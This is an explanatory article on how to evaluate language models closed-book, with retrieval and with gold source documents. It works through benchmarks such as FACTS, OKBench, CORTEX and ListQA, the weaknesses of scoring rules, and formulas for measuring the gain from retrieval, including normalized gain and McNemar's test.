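# Zero-shot and retrieval-augmented evaluation of language models: telling stored knowledge from the use of sources

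## What do zero-shot and retrieval-augmented tests measure?

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Training adjusts numbers in the model, called parameters or weights, which come to store some of the text's content. The model can therefore state many facts without looking anything up. Its parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone. It can also work from documents that a search system fetches for it or that it finds by running searches itself.

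In a zero-shot test, also called a closed-book test, the model receives only the question. In a retrieval-augmented test, it also receives passages that a search system has fetched. The zero-shot score is only a rough measure of stored knowledge. The retrieval-augmented score depends on several abilities, including stored knowledge, so it does not separately measure how well the model uses sources.

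### One question in both tests

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests language models with questions such as who played harmonica on the theme song of the American television series *The Rockford Files*. The listed answer is Tommy Morgan, and the researchers stored a link to a Wikipedia article that confirms it.

In the closed-book version, the prompt (the text the model receives) contains only an instruction, such as to reply with just a name, and the question. The model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with only its weights to draw on.

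Before a retrieval-augmented test can run, someone has to choose a collection of documents and cut it into passages. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, used the December 2018 version of Wikipedia and split every article into 100-word passages, 21 million in all. A neural network turned each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, and an index stored the vectors. When a question comes in, a second network turns it into a vector too. The retriever, the component that picks passages, ranks them by the inner product of the question vector and the passage vector, which is large when the two point in similar directions, and keeps the k highest-ranked passages, called the "top k".

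In *RALLE*, Hoshi, Miyashita and colleagues (2023) kept the top five out of 22.2 million passages. Their system then put those passages in a prompt with the question, and the model wrote an answer. For the harmonica question, one of the five might come from the article on Tommy Morgan. Another might be a distractor, which is a passage that resembles the question without answering it, such as one that describes the composers of the theme but never mentions the harmonica.

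Lewis and colleagues handled the last step differently. Their model read the question with each passage separately and then added up the results:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y a possible answer and z one of the top k passages. An answer scores high if it is likely given the passages that the retriever rates highly. If all the passages are put into one prompt instead, the model has to weigh them itself.

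### Scoring the answer

Exact match is the oldest scoring rule and takes the least effort to apply. A script lowercases the model's answer and the listed answers, removes articles, punctuation and extra spaces, and accepts the model's answer only if it then matches a listed one. If the listed answer is "Tommy Morgan", the script accepts "Tommy Morgan." but rejects "It was Tommy Morgan" because of the extra words.

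Some evaluators use the name "exact match" for a looser rule. *NanoKnow* (2026), a study of small models whose training text is fully known, counts an answer as an exact match if a listed answer appears anywhere in the output. The two rules can give very different scores. Hoshi and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B, an open model, on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries. Without documents, 19.6% of its answers equalled a listed answer and 37.4% contained one. Scores under the stricter rule can also change for reasons that have little to do with knowledge or reading. On the quiz questions of TriviaQA, going from five passages to ten cut the same model's exact-match score from 71.1% to 59.3%, while the share of outputs containing a listed answer hardly changed (83.9% and 82.8%). Most of that drop must come from how the model phrased its answers.

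The alternative is a judge, a second language model that reads the question, the listed answer and the response and decides whether the response matches the listed answer. A judge can accept "It was Tommy Morgan" and can recognize a refusal. Judges also make mistakes, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points to evidence that they sometimes accept long wrong answers. The risk seems smaller for short factual answers. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues found that judges built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of grades, though two judges can share an error.

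### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

In much of the literature, "zero-shot" means that the prompt contains no worked examples, whether or not it includes documents. A one-shot prompt contains one solved question before the real one, and a few-shot prompt contains several. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, varied the number of examples but kept all of its question-answering runs closed-book. On TriviaQA the model scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. On WebQuestions, another set of web queries, the corresponding scores were 14.4%, 25.3% and 41.5%.

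The model's score rose from 14% to 41% when it was given a few solved questions, with the same weights and no documents. The first score therefore understated what the model could do, probably because the model needed to see what sort of answer the test required.

A retrieval-augmented run can therefore be zero-shot in this sense, if its prompt contains passages and a question but no solved examples. Here, however, a zero-shot test has neither documents nor examples, and "closed-book" means only that the documents are missing. A fair comparison with a retrieval-augmented run uses the same number of examples in both tests.

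### Where the tests come from

The term "closed-book question answering" comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020). Question-answering systems of the time mostly read a supplied article or searched for one, as in an open-book exam. Roberts and colleagues took datasets made for such systems, removed the documents and gave only the questions to T5, a family of Google models. Scores on Natural Questions rose from 25.9% for the 220-million-parameter version to 32.6% for the 11-billion-parameter one. These runs were not zero-shot in either sense, because the researchers had first fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on questions and answers from the same datasets.

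Lewis and colleagues published retrieval-augmented generation a few months later. Their best system, whose generator had only about 400 million parameters, scored 44.5% on Natural Questions, against 36.6% for the strongest closed-book T5. On WebQuestions the two were nearly equal, at 45.5% and 44.7%.

*KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) then brought eleven datasets onto a single Wikipedia snapshot of 5.9 million articles. It linked each answer to the pages that support it, which makes it an early large collection of source-linked questions. It also introduced a stricter score, which gives a system a point only if the answer is right and the retriever ranks a complete set of the supporting pages at the top.

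### Why a closed-book score misreads stored knowledge

Exact match can reject a correct answer because it is worded differently from the listed one. Roberts and colleagues checked by hand 150 answers that exact match had rejected and found that only 62% were wrong. Of the rest, twenty differed from the listed answer only in phrasing, twenty were correct but missing from the list, and seventeen belonged to questions that nobody could answer without knowing the date or article behind them. Correcting for these cases raised T5's score on that set to 57.8.

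In *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the wording problem as the model generates its answer. They built 19,137 questions from YAGO, a curated database of facts, and gave every possible answer one official name, its Wikipedia title. For a question about what a monument is made of, their program collects every material in the database and arranges the names in a prefix tree, where names that begin alike share a branch. At each step, the model can only choose a token that continues a name in the tree. It can list several answers and is scored by F1, which balances the share of its answers that are correct against the share of all correct answers that it lists. Despite the word "retrieval" in the method's name, the model sees no documents, and its weights do not change.

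Llama 3.1 70B scored 32.3 F1 under ordinary generation and 46.0 with the constraint. The 8-billion-parameter version went from 20.8 to 33.0, slightly above the larger model's unconstrained score. When asked about the Washington Square Arch in New York, an unconstrained model replied in a full sentence that it is made from marble. This answer failed because the listed answer is "Tuckahoe marble".

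Some of the gain may not be knowledge that the usual test overlooks, because a list of materials standardises names but also turns an open question into a very long multiple-choice one. El Hamdani and colleagues checked this by replacing the short lists with a single tree of 3.6 million entities. The 70B model then scored 35.8, with only about a quarter of its improvement remaining, and the 8B model scored 29.1, with about two thirds remaining. Blind guessing does not explain the rest of the improvement, because always giving the most common answer to each type of question scores only 5.1. But picking the right name from a list is closer to recognising a fact than to recalling it, so 46.0 is best read as a generous estimate of what a user could get out of the model.

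Some failures remain even when a judge accepts different wording. Calderon and colleagues gave 13 models Wikipedia passages that broke off just before a fact and checked whether the models could supply it. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of 2,150 facts. They then asked about each fact in four ways, two of them reversed so that the usual answer became the subject of the question. These two models failed on roughly a quarter to a third of the facts when they answered without reasoning, and on 11–12% when they reasoned first. The standard is strict, since one weak result among the four questions counts as failure, while a single success in context is enough to show storage. Even so, reasoning changed the results so much that a closed-book score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states whether the model could reason first.

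Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked inside three smaller models. They drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions and trained a simple classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones by the model's internal activity. In 9% of the questions the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it in those 1,000 attempts. Prompting can bring out some hidden knowledge. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, had Google's PaLM 62B write out a relevant passage from memory before answering, and its score on Natural Questions rose from 25.8% to 28.7%. (They also took a vote over 20 such attempts, which may explain part of the rise.)

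Guessing pushes the score the other way. Where a question offers fixed options, there is a standard correction:

k = (acc − c) / (1 − c)

Here acc is the measured accuracy, c is the accuracy of blind guessing, and k is the estimated share of facts that the model has stored. *CLADE* (2026) tested whether a model with half a billion parameters could pick the disease that matched a drug from five options. The model was right 25.1% of the time on facts that the drug's Wikipedia article did not mention. Chance is 20%, so k = 0.051 / 0.8, or about 6%.

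The formula assumes that each answer is either recalled or picked at random, but models often do something in between. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) describes a test in which six leading models were asked about documents they could not see and told to guess if unsure. Random guessing on the yes/no and either-or questions would have produced correct answers to about 3% of the whole set, and the models did better than chance on those questions. A random guess is unlikely to be right on an open question such as the harmonica one, but a model may still name a well-known session player and happen to be right.

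The usual scoring encourages guessing, because a wrong answer scores no lower than an admission of ignorance. In the closed-book part of FACTS, whether OpenAI's o3 or GPT-5 appears to have the better memory depends on how refusals are scored. o3 answered 57.0% of the questions correctly and declined 1.9%, while GPT-5 answered 55.7% correctly and declined 13.3%. Of the questions each model attempted, GPT-5 answered 64.3% correctly and o3 58.2%.

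### What goes into a retrieval-augmented score

Suppose a system with five passages in its prompt gets the harmonica question wrong. The retriever may have missed the article on Tommy Morgan, or the model may have been given the article but overlooked the relevant sentence or taken a name from a distractor. The score is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the retriever or the model needs to improve.

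Harder questions require the system to combine several facts. One question in FACTS asks for the sum of the birth years of three boxers, a Briton, a Moroccan and a Dane, each identified only through the Olympic Games. The system has to identify all three, find their birth years and add them. If every part of the answer is based on the supplied documents, this is called grounded synthesis.

A system's score can also depend on how often it declines to answer. In KILT, the collection contains evidence for every question, so a system loses nothing by always answering. In the search part of FACTS, Gemini 3 Pro answered 83.8% of all questions correctly and Claude 4.5 Opus 73.2%, but Claude declined 16.9% of the questions and Gemini only 4.4%. On the questions they attempted, their accuracy was almost the same, at 87.6% for Gemini and 88.2% for Claude.

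Finally, a model can still answer from memory when the prompt contains passages, and an ordinary retrieval-augmented score does not distinguish these answers from ones drawn from the passages. Lewis and colleagues found that when no retrieved passage contained the answer, their system still answered 11.8% of Natural Questions items correctly. KILT's stricter score, which counts a correct answer only if the system also ranks the supporting page first, suggests that such cases may be common. On TriviaQA, the same kind of system scored 71.3% by ordinary exact match and 38.1% by the stricter score. Recall from memory cannot explain the whole gap, because the answer may have been on a lower-ranked page or one that the annotators had not listed. For Natural Questions, Petroni and colleagues found additional supporting pages that raised the average from 1 to 1.57 per question.

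### The FACTS Leaderboard

One response is to test the abilities separately. Cheng and colleagues, most of them at Google, did this in December 2025 with FACTS, a suite of four benchmarks that cover memory, search, the use of a supplied document, and questions about images. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, would keep some of the questions private and run the tests. The overall score is the plain average of the four accuracies.

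| Part | What the model has | How the researchers chose the questions | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric | The question only | Single facts confirmed by Wikipedia; five open-weight models had all failed on them | Agreement with the listed answer, according to Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Search | The question and a web search tool | Mostly multi-step questions; Gemini 2.5 Flash had failed on them without search | Agreement with the listed answer, according to Gemini 2.0 Flash |
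| Grounding | A request and a document of up to 32,000 tokens | Requests that people wrote for long answers | Every claim has support in the prompt and the response meets the request, according to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 |

At launch, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score, 68.8. It scored 76.4 on Parametric, 83.8 on Search, 69.0 on Grounding and 46.1 on images. In March 2026, the newsletter writer Mikhail Doroshenko reported that its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, ranked first on both Parametric (78.9) and Search (85.6).

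The separate scores are useful for comparing models on one ability. Claude 4.5 Opus, for instance, scored 30.6 on Parametric, far behind Gemini 3 Pro, but was much closer on Search. A model's Search score minus its Parametric score (7.4 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 42.6 for Claude 4.5 Opus) is not a sound measure of its retrieval gain, or how much searching adds. The two scores come from different questions, which the researchers filtered against different models and graded with different judges.

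Subtracting a model's Parametric score from its Search score can greatly understate how much searching helps. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 60.0 on Search and 30.7 on Parametric, a difference of about 29 points. But the researchers had removed from the Search set every question that this model answered correctly without searching. Its unaided score on the remaining questions should therefore be close to zero, and its gain from searching close to 60 points, about twice the difference between the published scores. The published scores don't allow even this rough correction for the other models, because it would require a closed-book run on the same questions.

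## How do source-linked questions make the two scores comparable?

A source-linked question, such as the harmonica question in FACTS, comes with one or more documents that support its answer. An evaluator can therefore add a third condition to the closed-book and retrieved ones. In this gold-document condition, which many papers call "oracle", the evaluator puts the linked source in the prompt, so the model doesn't need a search to find it.

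The questions stay the same and only the documents change, so it makes sense to subtract one score from another. The gold score minus the closed-book score shows how much the evidence helps the model, and the gold score minus the retrieved score shows how much of that gain is lost in the search. There are other measures of gain, but subtraction is enough to interpret the three scores.

### Reading the three scores

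*CORTEX* (2026) describes a set of 917 Chinese questions, each built from two documents. Eight models answered them with no documents, after searching a pool of 6,000 documents once or several times, and with both gold documents in the prompt. These are the accuracies (in %) of three of the models on "bridge" questions, where a fact in one document leads to the other:

| Model | No documents | One search | Several searches | Gold documents |
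|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 47.2 | 58.4 | 60.9 | 96.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.1 | 65.7 | 52.5 | 82.5 |
| GPT-4o | 26.6 | 26.9 | 33.8 | 77.5 |

Having the two gold documents raised GPT-5.4's score by 48.9 points. One search raised it by 11.2 points, which is 37.7 fewer. GPT-4o gained 50.9 points with the right documents but almost nothing from one search, so without the last column it would look unable to use documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score after a single search, but it scored well below GPT-5.4 when both had the gold documents.

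The retriever's mistakes are only part of the gap between the retrieved and gold conditions. In this test the models wrote their own search queries, so a badly worded query adds to the gap. Distractors can also mislead a model even when the right document is in the prompt. The gold condition removes all these problems at once, so the gap alone doesn't show which of them mattered.

Sometimes the two scores hardly differ. Cengiz (2026), in *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law*, used 300 questions from the entrance examinations for Polish legal traineeships. Each question has three options, and the official key lists the article of law that supports the right one (the gold article). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 92.7% correctly without documents, 96.3% with articles from one of the retrieval methods and 94.3% with the gold article. Neither the rise to 96.3% nor the drop to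 94.3% was statistically significant. The model could usually eliminate the wrong options without consulting the law, so documents could improve its score only slightly. They clearly helped when it had to name the article behind its answer, which it did correctly for 47.0% of the questions without documents and 70.3% with the gold article.

### Making the questions

The first step is to choose a source that is in the collection the retriever searches. Of Cengiz's 300 questions, 27 cited articles that were missing from the collection, and another nine had references that the software could not resolve. That left 264 questions for scoring the search.

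Next, a person or a language model reads the source and writes a question that can be understood without seeing it. For *UNIDOC-BENCH* (2025), annotators saw only the question and judged whether someone with a large database of documents could understand and answer it without ambiguity. "What is the logo in the image?" fails this test, but a question about the benefits of solar energy listed in a 2022 Department of Energy report passes because it names the report.

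Naming the source makes a question clear but also shows the retriever which article to fetch. *AuthTrace* (2026) therefore forbids question writers to use the article's title, any hint of it, or phrases such as "in this article". Writers must instead make the question specific with details from the text. A question that begins "According to the article" is unfair in two of the three conditions, because the closed-book model can't know which article is meant and the retriever has little to search for. Only the gold condition works as intended, so the evidence looks more valuable than it is.

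The third step is to check that the source supports the answer and that no other answer is correct. AuthTrace handles the first check by requiring direct quotations as evidence. The second is harder because the question writer has looked at only one document. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", which its question-writing system revised because it was ambiguous. Ambiguity can exaggerate the value of documents, because a closed-book model may name a different valid case and be marked wrong, while a model that has the gold document will tend to name the listed one.

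Experts disagree about which questions are good enough. For *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), a test of knowledge of British public health guidance, two experts reviewed 150 generated multiple-choice questions. They agreed on 81% of them, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.39. Better prompts and a newer model improved the questions more than checking did. An automatic check classed 44% of a sample from an early version as invalid, and about 8% of the final version.

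Once a question has passed, the evaluator stores it with its answer and the link. The question may still be too easy to search for, because writers tend to reuse words from the passage they are looking at. This favours BM25, a retriever that ranks documents by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight.

Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, compared 1,851 questions that a Google tool generated from a Warsaw faculty's web pages and documents with 322 questions from its students. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' 6.8. Depending on the retriever, the right source was among the top five results for 82–90% of the generated questions, but only 53–55% of the student questions that had a single source. Adding BM25 to a retriever that compares vectors raised the rate from 84.9% to 89.6% on the generated questions, but made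 no real difference on the students' questions (54.5% without BM25 and 52.7% with it).

The generated questions were longer and more detailed as well as closer to the source, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of copied wording. BM25 also has advantages that don't depend on copying. In *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026), a study of business questions, it still led vector-based retrieval by 10 to 12 points on paraphrased questions. Paraphrasing usually keeps names and other exact terms, which BM25 can still match.

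Generated questions can still be useful for comparing retriever settings. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) compared them with human questions on four datasets. The two kinds of questions produced similar rankings of retriever settings, such as the number of passages, but the best answering model often differed between them. This may be because the generated questions and answers were closer to the style of some models. The study covered only four retriever settings and five models, but its results suggest caution about choosing a model on generated questions alone.

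### OKBench

*OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) automates the whole process for news. Its program collects the past day's articles from 29 outlets. GPT-4.1 reads each article and writes five four-option questions, such as which hospital admitted Pope Francis on February 14, 2025. The researchers instruct it to use full names and dates, to make the wrong options the same type as the right one, and to write questions that nobody could answer without the article.

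GPT-4.1 then checks each question in a separate step and rejects any that mention "the article", leave the date unclear, or refer to a person or event too vaguely. A day's set has about 2,000 questions and costs roughly four dollars to produce. In an open-ended version, the model being tested sees no options and must give a short answer that matches the article's wording.

Li and colleagues had people check samples of the questions. In one check, four annotators tried to answer 25 questions each before reading the articles and got 10 out of 100 right. After reading, they got all 100 right. In a second check, on questions from a different day, annotators found 92% clear, but only 66% both clear and fresh, meaning that the answer was new. They often disagreed about freshness. One question that failed asked when the boxer George Foreman was born, a fact that was not new even if it appeared in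 that day's paper.

The researchers tested models on the 2,350 questions from March 22, 2025. The table gives accuracy in % for some of these models. "BM25" means that the prompt contained the top three results from that day's news.

| Model | Multiple choice, closed-book | Multiple choice, BM25 | Multiple choice, gold | Open-ended, closed-book | Open-ended, gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 28.2 | 50.2 | 55.2 | 4.5 | 70.9 |
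| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.6 | 47.5 | 55.1 | 2.8 | 74.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 31.1 | 54.4 | 59.1 | 4.6 | 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.7 | 86.0 | 90.6 | 7.0 | 85.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 44.2 | 90.7 | 94.1 | 10.5 | 86.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9 | 93.4 | 94.8 | 2.7 | 82.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54.0 | 95.3 | 96.2 | 17.2 | 89.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 95.0 | 95.7 | 16.1 | 90.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 56.3 | 95.5 | 96.5 | 13.8 | 90.9 |

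Without documents, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model led the 1.5-billion-parameter one by almost 15 points on multiple choice. With each question's gold source article, the lead shrank to 6 points. Nearly every model scored almost as well with BM25 retrieval as with the gold article.

The models with a billion parameters or fewer stayed below 60% on multiple choice even with the right article in the prompt. Li and colleagues attribute this to very small models' limited reading comprehension. But given the article, Llama 3.2 1B scored 74.7% when it had to produce the answer itself and only 55.1% when it chose from four options. The multiple-choice format therefore probably explains much of its low score.

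#### Why models beat chance on fresh news

Blind guessing among four options would score 25%, yet several models scored above 50% on the day's news without access to it. Li and colleagues attribute this to many stories having run for months, so that a model already had information about the people and the background. One sample question is about what share of GDP Britain would spend on defence. A model trained on earlier coverage could rule out some options without having seen the announcement. Larger models store more background knowledge, which would explain most of their lead. Some questions, like the one about Foreman, were about old facts.

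The open-ended scores are a better measure of how much the models knew. GPT-4o scored 60.0% on multiple choice without documents. The standard correction for guessing implies that it knew about 47% of the answers, but it produced only 17.7% of them when it saw no options. The correction fails here because the models could often narrow the options down. *LiveNewsBench* (2026), which also asks for short answers about recent news, reports low scores for all models without search.

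#### The retriever comparison

Li and colleagues also compared BM25 with two vector-based retrievers, DPR and ColBERT v2. DPR uses one vector for each question or document, while ColBERT v2 uses one per token and matches the question's tokens to the document's. Llama 3.1 8B answered the multiple-choice questions with only the top result from the one-day collection in its prompt. The second column shows how often that result was the linked article.

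| Retriever | Linked article ranked first (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 58.7 | 90.5 |
| ColBERT v2 | 52.6 | 80.1 |
| DPR | 41.1 | 66.3 |

The choice of retriever made a difference of 24 points for the same model and questions. With ten results in the prompt, the gap between BM25 and DPR fell to about 8 points (92.6% and 84.2%). Li and colleagues suggest that news questions suit word matching because they are full of names, and that DPR and ColBERT did worse because their training data came from other kinds of text. The rules for writing the questions probably helped BM25 too, because a question that must stand alone needs full names and exact dates, which are the rare words BM25 relies on.

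BM25 put the linked article first for only 58.7% of the questions, but the model answered 90.5% correctly. Its own knowledge cannot account for the difference, since it scored just 30.9% without documents. Suppose that it answered 94.8% of the questions correctly when the linked article came first, as it did in the gold condition. Those questions would contribute 0.587 × 94.8 = 55.7 points. The other 34.8 points must come from the 41.3% of questions for which BM25 ranked a different article first, so the model answered about 84% of those correctly as well. For DPR, the same calculation gives about 46%. (The published rates for the linked article are all whole fractions of 470, a fifth of the question set, so they may come from a sample. The estimates are rough.)

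The most likely reason is that several outlets covered the same events. When BM25 missed the linked article, it often found another that contained the answer.

### ListQA

OKBench mainly shows that documents narrow the gap between models' scores. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) found that documents can also change which model scores higher on questions whose answers are lists. Annotators wrote 9,045 questions from Wikipedia tables, and at least two other people checked each one. One question asks which Bruno Mars songs were nominated for a choreography award between 2010 and 2024 with Mars as both performer and choreographer. Harder questions also ask for details about each item, such as who received an award.

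A program pairs each item in the model's list with the closest item in the listed answer, and a judge model marks each pair right or wrong to produce an F1 score. An audit of 481 questions found errors in 1.7% of them.

Without documents, no model scored above 37 unless it could reason before answering. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran then gave nine models the Wikipedia page behind each question. All nine improved by 34 to 65 points, and their ranking changed. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, rose from 16.0 to 80.5, overtaking GPT-5.4 mini (27.0 to 75.8) and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (20.4 to 70.6).

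The reordering shows that a model can be better at using a source than its closed-book score suggests. Gemma has the lowest closed-book score of these three models but does best when the right page is in the prompt. Still, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were first and second in both rankings, and the two smallest models were at the bottom of both.

Some of the improvement may not come from reading. The listed answer comes from a single table, so a closed-book model loses points if it remembers a valid item missing from the table, while a model that copies from the table does not. The prompt also changed to instruct models to use only the supplied page. The experiment didn't test models with retrieved pages, so it shows how much a perfect search could add but not how much a real one would.

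### What the link cannot guarantee

A link identifies one place where the answer can be found, but there may be others. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, measured how often this happens in a set of multi-turn conversations. They looked at searches where none of the top five documents was linked, which a simple evaluation counts as failures. A judge model found that the documents still contained the answer in 28% of these cases with their weakest retriever and 72% with their strongest. In one example, a user asks why glucose meters react only to glucose. The retriever found a passage that explains the enzyme involved, but the dataset lists it as irrelevant.

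The judge might have been too generous, so the researchers also tested whether a small model, Qwen3-4B, could answer from such documents. It answered 62–67% of questions correctly when the judge had found the answer in the documents, 23–30% when the judge had not, and 1% with no documents. So the judge was identifying documents that helped, though it sometimes erred. Missing links affect better retrievers most, because they find more of the useful documents that nobody has linked.

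Repetition within a document has a similar effect. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long reports, where the text often restates a figure from a chart. In their main sample, 19.5% of the questions had a copy of a needed fact outside the linked location, and a human check suggested the true share was closer to a third. Counting only the linked page as correct lowered the retrievers' measured success at rank one by 13 to 24 points when the copy was on another page, and by 3 to 5 points across all questions. The annotators had also marked the wrong page for 12 of 220 questions.

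These problems affect the retrieval score more than the answer score. An answer is right or wrong whichever document it came from, so the comparison between the three conditions still works. But the share of questions for which the retriever finds the linked document is only a lower limit on how often it finds the answer.

The gold document may also contain much more than the question requires. In ListQA, the model might have to find the answer in a few rows of a table on a very long page. Even shorter excerpts can include unnecessary material. In a second dataset that Yuan and colleagues examined, a third of the questions had linked excerpts, such as a table caption, that stated none of the needed facts. The gold score is therefore not a strict ceiling, because a retriever that returns one well-chosen paragraph may help a model more than the full page does.

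Linking each question to a passage instead of a page can reduce the excess, but it leaves more valid evidence unlinked. For one of Kochergin and Konovalov's stronger retrievers, 13% of the useful documents counted as misses came from other parts of the linked page.

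## How should the gain from retrieval be calculated?

Subtracting the closed-book score from the score with documents shows how many more questions a model gets right. It is less useful for comparing two models when one of them knew much more to begin with. Evaluators therefore use other measures too, and these can rank the same models differently. Let C be the closed-book score and R the score with documents, both as fractions of 1. Three common measures are:

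- points gained: R − C
- relative gain: (R − C) / C
- share of the remaining errors removed: (R − C) / (1 − C)

The table applies them to two open-ended results from OKBench, the test that Li and colleagues generated from a day's news. R is the score with the gold article in the prompt, and the gains were calculated from the unrounded scores.

| Model | C | R | Points gained | Relative gain | Errors removed |
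|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4.6% | 70.1% | 65.5 | 1,411% | 68.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.2% | 89.8% | 72.6 | 422% | 87.7% |

The small model's relative gain was more than three times the large model's, but the large model benefited more by the other two measures.

### What happens near 0% and 100%

Relative gain divides by C, so it becomes very large when C is close to zero and is undefined when C is zero. Gemma 3 1B answered about 109 of the 2,350 questions correctly without the article. If it had answered 24 fewer correctly, its relative gain would have been about 1,840% instead of 1,411%, while its points gained would have risen by only one.

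Points gained have the opposite problem, because a model that scores C% without documents can't gain more than 100 − C points. In Cengiz's test on Polish law, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 92.7% without documents, so it could gain at most 7.3 points. Retrieved articles raised its score by 3.6 points, which removed about half of its errors even though the gain looks small. That fraction is fragile too, because 3.6 points is only 11 of the 300 questions.

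The share of errors removed has long been used in physics teaching, where it is called normalized gain. In *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort*, Hake gives the example of a class that improves from 44% to 63%, gaining 19 of a possible 56 points, or 0.34. Hake used the measure to compare courses whose students started at different levels, but it may not remove the effect of the starting level. *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) found that normalized gain favoured groups with high starting scores and advised researchers not to use it.

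The measure also handles losses badly. A fall from 90% to 80% doubles a model's errors and counts as −100%, while any fall from a perfect score counts as minus infinity. *Content Sequencing and its Impact on Student Learning in Electromagnetism* (2019) describes a variant, normalized change, that divides a fall by the starting score instead, so the fall from 90% to 80% counts as −11%.

If the evaluator has also run the gold-document condition, the gain can be compared with the gain from perfect search. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, uses this ratio, where G is the gold-document score:

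(R − C) / (G − C)

In the CORTEX results, a single search gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 69% of the gain it got from the gold documents, GPT-5.4 23% and GPT-4o less than 1%. This ratio makes sense only if G is higher than C, and Xia marks other cases as invalid. The ratio is also unstable when G and C are close. On the Polish law questions, retrieved articles gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 225% of the gold-document gain, because the gold article raised its score by only 1.6 points.

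### Answers kept and answers acquired

Documents can supply answers that a model didn't know, but they can also lead it to abandon answers that it had right. All of these measures combine the two effects. To separate them, take N questions and sort them by the closed-book result. The model got N × C of them right and N × (1 − C) wrong. Let K be the share of the right answers that the model keeps when it has documents, and A the share of the wrong ones that it now gets right. With documents it answers N × C × K + N × (1 − C) × A questions correctly. Dividing by N gives:

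R = C × K + (1 − C) × A

Subtracting C from both sides gives the points gained:

R − C = (1 − C) × A − C × (1 − K)

The first term is the answers acquired and the second is the answers lost.

Suppose that two models both keep 95% of the answers they know and acquire 50% of those they don't. One knows 60% of the answers and the other 20%:

| | Knows 60% | Knows 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers kept | 0.60 × 0.95 = 57% | 0.20 × 0.95 = 19% |
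| Unknown answers acquired | 0.40 × 0.50 = 20% | 0.80 × 0.50 = 40% |
| Score with documents | 77% | 59% |
| Points gained | 17 | 39 |

The second model gains more than twice as many points, although both are equally good at using documents, because it starts with more wrong answers to correct. With the same skill, a model that already knew 91% of the answers would gain nothing, because it would lose as many right answers as it gained. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes the same effect in models that revise their own answers. When most answers are already right, spoiling a small share of them can outweigh fixing a large share of the wrong ones.

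The share of errors removed comes closer to treating the two models equally, at 42.5% and 48.8%, but it still differs. Dividing the last formula by 1 − C shows why:

(R − C) / (1 − C) = A − (1 − K) × C / (1 − C)

The measure equals A only if the model keeps every known answer. Otherwise the penalty for lost answers grows with C.

K and A are therefore better for comparing how well models use documents, but each model's A comes from a different set of questions. The 40% of questions that the stronger model fails are probably more obscure than the 80% that the weaker one fails, and their documents may be harder to read. Evaluators can reduce this problem by comparing the models on questions that both fail without documents.

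### Is the gain larger than chance would produce?

Because the same questions appear in both conditions, an evaluator can look at what happened to each one. If the model that knows 60% answers 100 questions, the results form a two-by-two table:

| | Right with documents | Wrong with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Right closed-book | 57 | 3 |
| Wrong closed-book | 20 | 20 |

McNemar's test uses only the 23 questions on which the result changed. If documents made no difference overall, each change would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare two models on Yiddish, calculates how often 23 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 20 to 3. The answer is about once in 2,000. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual approximation, where b and c are the numbers of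 changes in each direction:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here it is 16² / 23 = 11.1, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

The test works the same way when the net effect is harmful. *Skill Following* (2026) examined models that can look up stored instructions while they program. It reports that, of 66 tasks, one Mistral model solved one only with the instructions and 31 only without them, a net loss of 45.5 percentage points.

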